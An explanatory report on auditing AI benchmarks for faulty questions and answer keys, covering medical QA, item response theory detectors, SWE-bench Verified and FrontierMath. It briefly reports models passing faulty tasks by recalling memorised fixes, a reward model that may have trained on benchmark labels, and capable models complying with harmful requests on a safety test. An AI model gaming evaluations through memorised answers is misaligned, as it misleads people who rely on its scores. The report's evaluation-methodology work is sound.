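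Of the 107 questions, 42 come from PubMedQA, whose questions ask whether a study supports a claim and accept "yes", "no" or "maybe". How far a qualified finding supports a claim is a matter of judgment. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday functioning, is an adequate measure on its own of how stroke patients fare. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". Another question is about predicting the success of fertility treatment. The key is "maybe", but all twelve answered "yes". If the auditors could only have marked each key right or wrong, they might have called more of these keys wrong.

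Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed their order. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had tied at 86.83%, but after the removal Flash scored 89.87% and Pro 89.56%. These scores imply that Pro had matched the key on 28 of the deleted questions and Flash on 19, so Flash moved ahead because Pro lost more credited answers.

If the researchers had deleted only the 25 questions with wrong or outdated keys, Flash would have gained 0.5 to 0.7 points instead of 3.0. The rest of the increase came from removing questions that had a defensible alternative answer or some ambiguity. Removing these is easier to justify than removing valid hard questions, but maintainers could also keep many of them and accept more than one answer.

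Deleting all 107 questions that every model missed, without auditing them first, would have raised both DeepSeek models' scores by 3.1 points, to 90.0%. The 42 questions whose answer keys the auditors upheld would have accounted for 1.3 points of that gain. As on ImageNet, the models' ranking would have stayed the same, so it would not have revealed the mistake.

The audit did not examine another 1,076 questions. On these, the four leading models agreed, but at least one of the twelve models was marked right and at least one was marked wrong. This group can include questions on which all four leading models gave a different answer from the key and a weaker model matched it, perhaps by luck. Such questions are good candidates for wrong keys, and unlike the 107, they can affect the ranking.

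### Whether the auditor shares the models' mistakes

The auditors flagged 61% of the keys that every model had rejected and none of those that every model had accepted. A reliable auditor could produce this pattern, but so could one that makes the same mistakes as the tested models. There were 59 flags on questions where at least eight models had agreed on an answer, and in 45 of them the second reviewer gave the same answer as the models. Without a clinician's judgment, this could mean that the models were right or that the reviewer shared their error. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore describe the questions that all the models missed as needing review, not as confirmed errors.

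The blind setup gives some protection. None of the twelve tested models comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the auditor was not judging its own answers or those of a closely related model. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 more recent models and found that only three effects had grown stronger, one of which was judges' preference for their own output. An auditor from the same family as a tested model could therefore favour that model's answers and flag the keys that contradict them.

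However, using another developer's model does not make the errors independent. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) argues that models share blind spots because they are trained on overlapping data and towards similar goals. People's errors are less alike because people have more varied experience and sources of information.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared models' agreement with each other to their agreement with people on 100 items from mathematics tutoring sessions. Three models and two people classified why a student was struggling, and the people then settled their disagreements to reach a consensus. Kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the human consensus. A majority vote of the three models reached 0.57 against that consensus, slightly below the best single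 model. If a maintainer had used these models to check the human labels, their strong agreement with each other would have made many of their objections look more convincing than they were.

The medical auditors upheld the answer key on 42 questions where all twelve models had rejected it, so they cannot have shared all of the models' errors. But they could see the key while choosing their own answers, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

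Telling the second reviewer to defend the key probably added less independence than it might seem. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous votes. Giving the models retrieved evidence against their answer worked better, overturning 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong votes and only 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. Irrelevant documents overturned 1.0% of the wrong votes, so the effect came from the content of the evidence. The medical reviewer did overturn 11 flags, but a reviewer that had to look up medical sources would be a better check.

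A reader without medical training can confirm some of the faults. One question refers to a figure that the data set does not contain, and another has a garbled option as its keyed answer. A third asks what to do first in an emergency. All the models chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. Any reader can see that two of the question's options are cut off, but deciding whether the keyed answer is right requires a clinician.

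It is harder to confirm that the keys every model accepts are correct. The auditors found no faults in 60 of these questions, but at the usual 95% confidence level the fault rate could still be as high as about 5%. That would be about 70 of the 1,448 questions that all the models solved, more than the 65 flagged among those they all missed. This calculation also assumes that the auditors would recognise a fault if they saw one. They will accept a key that reflects a misconception they share with the tested models, however many questions they examine. Guo's AI judges had a similar weakness and missed nearly all the known errors in a sample of ImageNet-A.

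### Human review of fifteen older benchmarks

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) combined the loosest panel rule with human review. The researchers took questions from fifteen benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. Developers had lost interest in these benchmarks because models already scored so highly on them. The researchers gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the key if the question was sound but the key was wrong, and removed the question if it was contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They kept valid questions however many models had missed them, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

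| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Keys corrected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 274 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 273 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 268 |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 173 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 184 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 164 |
| DROP (reading) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 209 |
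| VQA v2 (questions about photos) | 600 | 352 | all rewritten | 248 |

Across the fourteen text benchmarks, the team removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected only 26 answer keys. Most of the faults were in the questions. Changing the key could not fix, for example, a GSM8K problem in which a farmer with ten stalls divides new cows equally among "the twenty stalls", or a SQuAD 2.0 question that reads "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" because a worker had changed "is" to "isn't" to make it unanswerable.

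Removing questions suits the project's aim of building tests on which a perfectly reliable model would score 100%. It also narrows what the tests measure, since real users write unclear questions too. The team removed 59% of the VQA v2 sample, so the remaining questions may differ considerably from the original mix. The reviewers also had to decide whether each question was badly written or only hard to read, and the counts alone are not enough to tell how often they discarded an answerable one.

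A model can score points on faulty questions. In the GSM8K sample, 27 of the 300 questions (9%) had a fault, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. Leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K at the time. A model with that score on this sample would miss 15 questions, so it would match the recorded answer on at least 12 of the 27 faulty ones. It could have guessed what the question's author meant or memorized the answer. Removing faulty questions therefore removes some answers that were marked correct, as well as some that were marked wrong.

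The procedure still resembles a one-sided audit, because nobody inspected the questions on which every model's answer matched the key. Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge that all the models might interpret an ambiguous question the way its author did, and they call their error counts a lower bound.

### Failures that faulty questions had hidden

Before the revision, faulty questions explained more than half of the models' failures on most of the fifteen benchmarks. The remaining failures were real, and on most of the benchmarks no model answered every question correctly. One question says that somebody stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what "it" refers to. The right answer is the coffee, but OpenAI's o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 all chose the pen. Such failures can follow a pattern. When asked which of two events happened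 second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

Automatic deletion under the same rule would have hidden all of these failures and given every model on the panel a score of 100%. The revision revealed real failures because people read the flagged questions and put the valid ones back.

Cleaning can also change rankings more than it did in the medical audit. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place on one benchmark after Vendrow and colleagues revised it. When strong models take an easy test, a few questions can separate the top of the ranking from the bottom. More than half of the questions removed in the medical audit were ones every model had missed, so removing them could not change the order.

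The models that Vendrow and colleagues tested date from January 2025 or earlier, but unreliability on simple tasks has not disappeared. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

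## Item response theory on seven preference and multiple-choice benchmarks

The panels in the previous section gave equal weight to the votes of weak and strong models, but which models reject a key helps show whether it is wrong. The few models that answer a hard question correctly are usually the strongest ones, but if the question's key is wrong, the strongest models are usually the ones that reject it. Item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for human exams, can detect this difference. It estimates both the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question from one table of right and wrong answers.

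### The four-parameter curve

The version that matters here gives the probability P that a model with ability θ (theta) matches the answer key:

P = c + (d − c) × logistic(a(θ − b))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The four parameters describe the question:

- b is its difficulty, the ability at which P is halfway between c and d;
- a is its discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is;
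- c is the floor, the probability for a very weak model, which is about 0.25 if such models guess among four options;
- d is the ceiling, the probability for an arbitrarily strong model.

A valid question should have a ceiling, d, near 1, however difficult it is. A question with a wrong key should have a ceiling near 0, because a strong enough model would always choose the right answer instead of the keyed one. If d is below c, the curve falls as ability rises.

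Suppose 100 models answer two four-option questions. The models form five groups of 20 by ability, measured in standard deviations from the average model. The table shows how many models in each group choose the keyed answer to each question.

| Ability | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid hard question | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 40 |
| Question with a wrong key | 14 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

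The wrong key in this example is a common mistake, made by the question's writer and most weak models. On each question, sixty models give an answer that differs from the key, so a detector that only counts disagreement cannot distinguish the hard question from the one with the wrong key. But the correlation between a model's ability and matching the key is 0.38 for the hard question and −0.46 for the other.

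*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) plots three real MMLU questions that show both patterns. Success on one correlates at 0.84 with the score on the rest of the test. For the other two, the correlation is near zero or negative, and some otherwise strong models did worse on them than weaker ones.

### Forcing the ceiling to 0 and to 1

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) builds a detector from each item's ceiling, d. Simply flagging the items with the lowest estimates of d is unreliable because the estimates cluster near 0 and 1. Of 19,164 items, 12,357 had a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001, which leaves little basis for ranking the items within each group. The fitting procedure can also settle on a poor solution, as when it gave one mislabelled item a ceiling of 0.73.

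They therefore fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and let the other three parameters adjust each time. They measured each fit by its average log-likelihood per model, which is closer to zero when the curve predicts the models' answers better. The item's score is the log-likelihood with d = 0 minus the log-likelihood with d = 1. A positive score means a falling curve fits better, so the item is probably mislabelled.

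For the invented question with the wrong key, the best falling curve has a log-likelihood of −0.56. With d fixed at 1, the curve cannot fall, so the best fit is flat at 40%, with a log-likelihood of −0.67. The score is about +0.12. For the hard question, the rising curve fits better and the score is about −0.10.

The ability estimates come from the same answers, so wrong answer keys could distort them. Land and Bikel therefore first estimated ability from the 16,300 items on which success correlated positively with scores on the rest of the subset. They then held those estimates fixed while fitting every item.

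### Results for 114 models and 20,986 items

Three of the seven benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions written by experts, and the other two are multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems. The other four, RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, are preference benchmarks, which developers use to test models that grade other models' answers. Each item has a request, two or four replies, and a key showing which reply is best.

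The 114 models date from 2023 to 2026 and range from a very small open model to leading commercial ones. Land and Bikel left out models whose results were too similar to another model's. They also removed 137 items whose most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer.

Checking the answer keys for about 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so GPT-5.4 supplied reference labels. For each item, it read arguments from up to three models that supported the key and up to three that opposed it, then labeled the key right, wrong or "subjective", meaning both answers were acceptable.

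| Ranking of items | Average precision | Precision in the top 100 | Precision in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced ceilings | 0.843 | 98% | 95% |
| Disagreement among the ten strongest models | 0.761 | 89% | 91.5% |
| Lowest estimated ceiling | 0.703 | 95% | 87% |
| Disagreement among all models | 0.533 | 80% | 73.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing which models are strong. Just counting how many of the ten strongest models reject the answer key achieves nearly three quarters of the gain over plain disagreement.

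The table leaves out the subjective items, which this report counts as ambiguous. If they count as correct flags, 81% of the 874 items with a positive score had a problem, and the other 166 or so were valid. GPT-5.4 also found a problem in about 3% of the unflagged items, or roughly 550, so the detector's recall was only a little over half.

The method needs many models. Precision in the top 100 stayed at 97% with 57 models but fell to 85% with 15. With seven models it was 71%, lower than the 75% for plain disagreement.

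### What the flagged items were

Land and Bikel read every item that scored above 0.05, except those from GPQA. Of the 522 items they read, 374 came from RM-Bench, which presents each reply in three styles. One bad label can therefore produce several flags, so there are fewer separate mistakes than flagged items.

The most common cause was a mechanical rule for choosing the better reply. For many RM-Bench items, the builders had a model plant errors in one reply and recorded the other as best. In one item, the user requests a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, whose code reads like a play. The rejected reply uses that language, but the reply recorded as best contains code in a different one.

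Other errors came from older benchmarks. In a GSM8K problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The answer key is 150, and the right answer, 240, is not among the options. A JudgeBench question about the path of a hawk's falling prey was copied from MMLU-Pro with its wrong key of 198.7 metres; the right answer is 209.1.

Some items had no single best answer, and most of these ranked lower. One is a request for a slogan for an environmental group, and both replies are reasonable. Every flagged MATH item that was reviewed lists the same answer twice in different notation.

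RM-Bench's hardest chat items are more difficult to judge. The recorded best reply is short, and the other is long, neatly formatted and supposed to contain a planted mistake. These items were designed to test whether models prefer style to substance. The detector flagged 112 of the 349 items it scored in this subset, or 32%. There was often a good reason to reject the short reply. In one item, the user asks for a program, and the recorded best reply restates the task in a sentence without giving any code. But models that prefer long answers would produce the same pattern, and GPT-5.4 may share that preference. Deleting all 112 items without reading them could remove some of the best evidence of the bias that the subset was built to measure.

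Skywork-Reward V2, which scores replies for use in training, matched the recorded answer on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have seen the labels in training or been tuned too closely to the benchmarks. Maintainers who delete wrong recorded answers without keeping a copy can no longer use them to check for these problems.

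### How far the reference labels can be trusted

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the 114 models. Land and Bikel repeated the analysis without its answers, and the ranking hardly changed. But if GPT-5.4 shares a mistake with the other strong models, the study would count a false flag as a correct one.

Land and Bikel assumed that all 165 GPQA answer keys in the study were right, rather than relying on GPT-5.4 to check them, because judging those questions takes expertise. The detector flagged six of the 165 (4%), and they counted all six as false flags. Only one was in the top 200, so the assumption can change the headline 95% precision by half a point at most. But GPQA makes up less than 1% of the items, so that figure is very little evidence of how precise the detector is on expert-level questions.

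The assumption is doubtful. David Rein, GPQA's lead author, discussed the test's mistakes in a post on an NYU website. When other experts answered the full collection of questions, they agreed with each question's writer 65% of the time, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they acknowledged. The Diamond set keeps only questions on which both experts agreed with the writer, or one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Rein put its share of sound questions between 74% and 100%, and guessed the true figure is near the top. Even if only 5% of the 165 keys were wrong, that would be about eight wrong keys, which is more than the detector flagged.

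The same NYU post explains why the detector can miss a flawed question. One GPQA question describes a quantum physics concept incorrectly, but an expert could still find the intended answer by elimination. Rein expects stronger models to become better at predicting what a question's writer had in mind. They would then do better on flawed questions, just as they do on valid hard ones. This may partly explain why the detector flagged only five of 1,296 GSM8K questions, although Vendrow and colleagues had found faults in 9% of their sample.

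### Human inspection of nine benchmarks

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, had people check the flags. Their method rests on a simpler argument. A benchmark that reports one average score treats its questions as measures of a single ability. A model that answers one question correctly should then be more likely to answer the others correctly too. Three statistics test this:

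- item-total correlation compares success on a question with the total score;
- tetrachoric correlation assumes that a continuous hidden skill lies behind each right or wrong answer, and estimates how strongly those skills are related for two questions;
- item scalability adds up how a question's results vary together with those of all the others, and compares the sum with chance.

If the benchmark measures one ability, none of these correlations should be negative. Truong and colleagues prove this for the Rasch model, a simple form of item response theory in which questions differ only in difficulty. If a test measures several abilities, a valid question can correlate negatively with the others.

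They applied the method to nine benchmarks, using the answers of 40 to 91 models on each. The benchmarks included GSM8K, medical exams, a Thai exam and AIR-Bench, a safety test based on regulations and company policies. For each benchmark, reviewers with relevant knowledge examined the 50 questions with the lowest average tetrachoric correlation. On the benchmark with the highest precision, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real fault.

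This figure is not directly comparable with Land and Bikel's 95%. The human reviewers used a standard that was independent of the models, but they also counted faulty grading as an error. In one GSM8K problem, the automatic grader rejected "$7.00" when the answer was 7 dollars, although the question writes prices that way. Truong and colleagues found faults in about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, and in 93% of those cases the fault was in the grading. Deleting the misgraded questions would throw away sound items, when the maintainers need only fix the grader and rescore the answers.

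An AIR-Bench prompt shows how a less capable model can do better on a safety item. The prompt is a slang request for a story about a scheming South Asian businesswoman, referred to as a "bird". Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds scored better because their stories did not stereotype anyone. The reviewer, who had helped create AIR-Bench, classed the prompt as ambiguous. However, a clearly worded harmful request could produce a similar pattern if only capable models understood it well enough to comply. A falling curve on a safety test may therefore come from a valid item that exposes a real danger.

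*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* found that difficulty alone is a poor guide to faulty questions. Using three sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, it measured how often each statistic ranked a randomly chosen bad item above a randomly chosen good one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 67% to 76% for estimated difficulty and 86% to 91% for a statistic based on how well success on one question predicts success on the others. The second statistic also assumes one dominant ability, and it may flag too many items on tests that combine several.

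### Items beyond every tested model

All these methods rely on some of the tested models being able to solve a valid item. If none can, the results depend on how the models fail. Suppose every group in the earlier example guesses, so five of 20 models match the key at each level of ability. The curve is then flat, the two forced fits are equally good, and random variation determines whether the score is slightly above or below zero.

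Suppose the weak models guess while the stronger ones increasingly choose the same tempting wrong option. The five groups might then match the key 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 times. The score is about +0.03, and the detector flags a valid item. The counts could be the same if the key were wrong and the tempting option were right. No statistic calculated from these answers alone can distinguish the two cases, as Land and Bikel acknowledge.

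The six flagged GPQA questions seem to fit this pattern. Weak models answered them almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible alternative. The highest-scoring question asks what researchers should do before running computer simulations of how a new natural molecule binds. The keyed answer is to combine predictions with laboratory tests, and the leading alternative is to analyse all of the molecule's forms and concentrate on the likeliest. The question's score is 0.136, higher than that of the invented wrong key, but we cannot tell from the models' answers which option is right.

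Items that every model gets wrong never reached this stage, because the filter had removed all items with identical answers. Land and Bikel read the 27 items that every generative model had failed and judged 22 mislabelled and five subjective, so none was both valid and hard. That is a good result for the method, but 24 of the 27 came from RM-Bench and none from GPQA. On ImageNet and the medical exams, the items that every model failed did include valid ones.

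Most of the 1,685 filtered items were ones that every model got right. About half of the items removed before fitting (933 of 1,822) came from safety subsets. The detector could not check these items' answer keys.

Land and Bikel also capped item difficulty at two standard deviations above the average model. Without the cap, precision in the top 200 fell by about 5 points. A plausible reason is that an item with a wrong key could then be fitted as a valid question too hard for every model. The cap helps when most such items are mislabelled, as they seem to be in preference benchmarks, but it may do harm on a test written to be too hard for current models.

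A weak panel makes the problem much worse. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested three panels of six models, asking every model each question 20 times. They flagged a question if weaker models beat stronger ones on it by more than chance could easily explain. On GPQA, they flagged 48% to 58% of the questions, the highest share among six benchmarks. Rein's figures imply that at most 26% of GPQA's full collection is flawed, so at least about half of the flagged questions must have been sound.

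On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, 62% of questions had flat curves for one panel of models. Asking the same models more often would not reveal a rise that begins only with stronger models. Hu and colleagues treat their flags as a reason to review a question, not as proof of a fault.

Results from newer models can resolve some of these cases. If newer models begin to choose a keyed answer that earlier models did not, the curve turns upward and the item starts to look valid. Land and Bikel recommend recalculating the scores as stronger models are released, which is possible only if maintainers have kept the flagged items.

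There is little room left for this on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, which means the model misses about seven of the 198 questions. Deleting those seven would raise its score to 100%, but Rein's range is wide enough that all or none of them could have wrong answer keys.

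## SWE-bench and FrontierMath: removing tasks compared with correcting them

SWE-bench uses a set of tests to grade each software repair, and a faulty test is harder to spot than a wrong letter in an exam's answer key. Reviewers found that a large share of its tasks were faulty, and later found the same in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. SWE-bench's maintainers deleted the tasks they doubted, while FrontierMath's maintainers corrected most of theirs.

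### How hidden tests score a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that a user reported and a developer later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a change to the code that should solve the problem.

The developers who made the original fix also added or changed tests, and the benchmark runs these on the model's patch. Some failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Others passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. The model is not given the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

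Software can grade any number of patches this way, but the developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every fix that might work. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that the code ignores a setting called "copy" and asked whether they were missing something. To pass the test, the code must warn that the setting is being phased out, in wording the developers agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see. A model that made the setting work instead would fail.

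### The 2024 filter

In 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators set out to remove such tasks. They had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the problem report was too vague to be fair and whether the tests rejected valid solutions. They could also report other serious faults, such as tests that are easy to game. A single rating of 2 or 3, which counted as severe, was enough to have a task removed.

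The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. Altogether the filter removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 539, of which 500 became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI called the filter "likely to be overzealous" and accepted more false alarms to be more confident that the remaining tasks were feasible.

Under this rule, false alarms add up even when each reviewer is careful. If each reviewer independently flags a valid task 10% of the time, at least one of the three will flag it 27% of the time. If the rate is 25%, perhaps because a task involves more code in a project the reviewer doesn't know well, the figure rises to 58%. Requiring two of the three to agree would have cut these figures to 3% and 16%, but also let more faulty tasks through.

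GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench with the best open-source scaffold (the software that lets a model read and edit files). It solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

The two scores give a rough idea of what the filter removed. If the 16% also holds for the 1,699 reviewed tasks, GPT-4o solved about 272 of them. At a rate of 33.2%, it solved about 180 of the 539 that passed the filter. That leaves about 90 solved tasks among the 1,160 removed, or about 8%. Those 90 were not impossible, although GPT-4o may have passed some because the tests were weak or because it had seen the original fix in training. The removed tasks that it failed include both impossible and merely hard ones, in unknown proportions.

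### Survival by difficulty

The reviewers also estimated how long an experienced developer would need for each task, assuming nothing was wrong with it. They estimated under an hour for 77.8% of the tasks, which leaves about 377 longer ones. SWE-bench Verified contains only 45 of these. OpenAI says it included as many long tasks as possible and chose the rest at random, so the 45 should be all the long tasks that passed, and the table is based on that assumption.

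| | Under an hour | Over an hour | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,322 | 377 | 1,699 |
| Passed the filter | 494 | 45 | 539 |
| Share that passed | 37% | 12% | 32% |
| In SWE-bench Verified | 455 | 45 | 500 |

A long task was about a third as likely to pass screening as a shorter one. If long tasks had passed at the same rate as shorter ones, about 141 would have remained. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, count just three tasks rated at over four hours, so a single success or failure in that group changes its score by 33 percentage points. This is a serious gap because OpenAI used the benchmark to track how well models work on their own, and long tasks are the best measure of that.

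The filter may have been right to remove many of the long tasks. According to Brand and Denain, the original fix changed an average of five lines of code for tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 14 for tasks rated at 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 for tasks rated at one to four hours. A larger fix introduces more names and details that its tests can depend on, so long tasks probably have unfair tests more often. If every removal was justified, 88% of the long tasks were faulty, compared with 63% of the shorter ones. That is possible, but the removals could equally include dozens of valid long tasks that one of three reviewers misjudged. OpenAI published all the ratings, so anyone can count how many long tasks only one reviewer rejected.

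The filter changed the difficulty of the test set, and Brand and Denain point out that it also favours clearly written reports with one well-defined solution. Working engineers often get vaguer requests and settle the details from context, and some of the removed tasks may have been solvable that way.

### Scores within difficulty bands

OpenAI anticipated the objection that it had only made the test easier. It compared SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset whose creators had picked easier tasks. On Lite, scores within each band of estimated difficulty seemed to stay the same as on the original benchmark, and only the share of tasks in each band changed. On Verified, scores also rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest. OpenAI took this as a sign that the filter had removed impossible tasks from every band.

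The loss of long tasks explains very little of GPT-4o's gain. If the model had solved none of the long tasks in the original benchmark, it would have needed to solve 20.6% of the shorter ones to score 16% overall. With the same success rates, it would score 18.7% on SWE-bench Verified, where 91% of the tasks are short. The change in the share of long tasks therefore accounts for at most 2.7 points of the 17.2-point rise. A shift among the shorter tasks towards those that take under 15 minutes could explain some of the rest.

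However, scores within a band would also rise if the filter removed valid tasks that were hard for models. For example, a band of 100 tasks might contain 20 that are impossible, 30 that are valid but hard, and 50 that are valid and easier. A model that solves 10% of the hard tasks and half of the easier ones would score 28%. Removing only the impossible tasks would raise its score to 35%, and removing 20 of the hard ones as well would raise it to 43%. OpenAI's comparison would look favourable in both cases.

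The bands could well hide such differences, because the time estimates are rough. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had engineers carry out four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes. Brand and Denain report that these tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but if they are typical, each band mixes easy tasks with much harder ones. The estimates are also of how long a person would take, and a task that is quick for a person may still be hard for a model.

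Impossible tasks probably caused much of the original benchmark's low scores, and the filter probably removed an unknown number of valid hard tasks along with them. Later audits support the first claim, since they found many faulty tasks even among the 500 that had passed the filter.

### Faulty tasks that passed the filter

In 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading systems had all failed, judged 14 invalid by a deliberately strict standard, and extrapolated to the rest.

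OpenAI's one-sided audit of February 2026, described earlier, found more faulty tasks. It found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it covered (59.4%), which is 16.4% of the whole set even if all the others are valid. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks, and another team rechecked every fault they reported, so the audit may have caught problems that a quicker inspection would miss.

In 49 of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, require a function named "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so a working patch that uses another one fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task from the algebra library SymPy is based on a change that fixed three separate problems, and its tests cover all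 three even though the description covers only one.

Both of these tasks look easy to repair. A maintainer could add the function's name to the first description and the two missing problem reports to the second. The repaired pylint task would be slightly easier than the developers' real job, because the name hints at their solution, but it would stay in the test.

Models sometimes solve faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new option called "edit_only" that the description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an option of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes, or details of them, from memory. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced most of the task's description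 and the fix.

Removing faulty tasks can therefore correct a ranking as well as distort one. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks, but one has memorised fixes and passes 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, while the other passes none. Without the faulty tasks, the first model scores 369 out of 418, or 88.3%, and the second scores 95.7%. The second model should rank higher here. But memorised fixes also help on valid tasks, and cleaning cannot remove that advantage. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

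### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI later also audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review marked 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before consulting the automated analysis, and marked 249 (34.1% of the benchmark) as broken.

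The reviews confirmed 70% and 87% of the flags, a higher precision than most of the detectors in earlier sections achieved. The filter had access to the tests and the models' failed attempts, which provide far more evidence than a predicted probability or a vote.

Neither the agents nor the engineers examined the other 445 tasks. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have missed tasks whose tests are too weak to catch an incomplete fix. The two reviews also differed most on weak tests. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). Using the agent review alone would have left in more of the faults that inflate scores.

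The best model on the benchmark scored 80.3%, which corresponds to 587 tasks. The engineers' findings leave at most 482 valid tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Even if it passed every task whose main fault was weak tests, at least 36 of the tasks it passed had some other main fault, such as a test that requires an unstated detail. It may have passed those by guessing or remembering what the developers did.

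Deleting the broken tasks could change the comparison between models in either direction. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 80.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%, which is about 472 tasks. On the 482 tasks the engineers did not mark as broken, GPT-5.6 Sol could score anywhere from 46% to 98%, and Claude Mythos 5 from 70% to 100%, depending on which tasks each had passed. Only results for individual tasks could narrow these ranges. OpenAI is also not a neutral auditor, since its model trails by almost 16 points on this benchmark, but the engineers' reviews suggest that the faults are probably real.

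OpenAI withdrew its recommendation rather than deleting or correcting the broken tasks, and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. It argued that reports and tests from open-source projects come out of long discussions and often do not fit together as a self-contained task.

### Corrections and removals in FrontierMath

FrontierMath originally had 350 problems. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, sorted 300 of them into Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. The other 50 form Tier 4, research-level mathematics. A model submits its answer as a short program, and software compares the program's output with the recorded answer. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so checking the answer key is also slow.

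Early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were far too low. When Epoch AI had experts review a random sample of problems a second time, about one in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The final figure was 42%, high enough that every problem that had seemed out of reach could have been faulty.

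The corrected version came out on June 12, 2026. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the number of corrections and removals.

| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |
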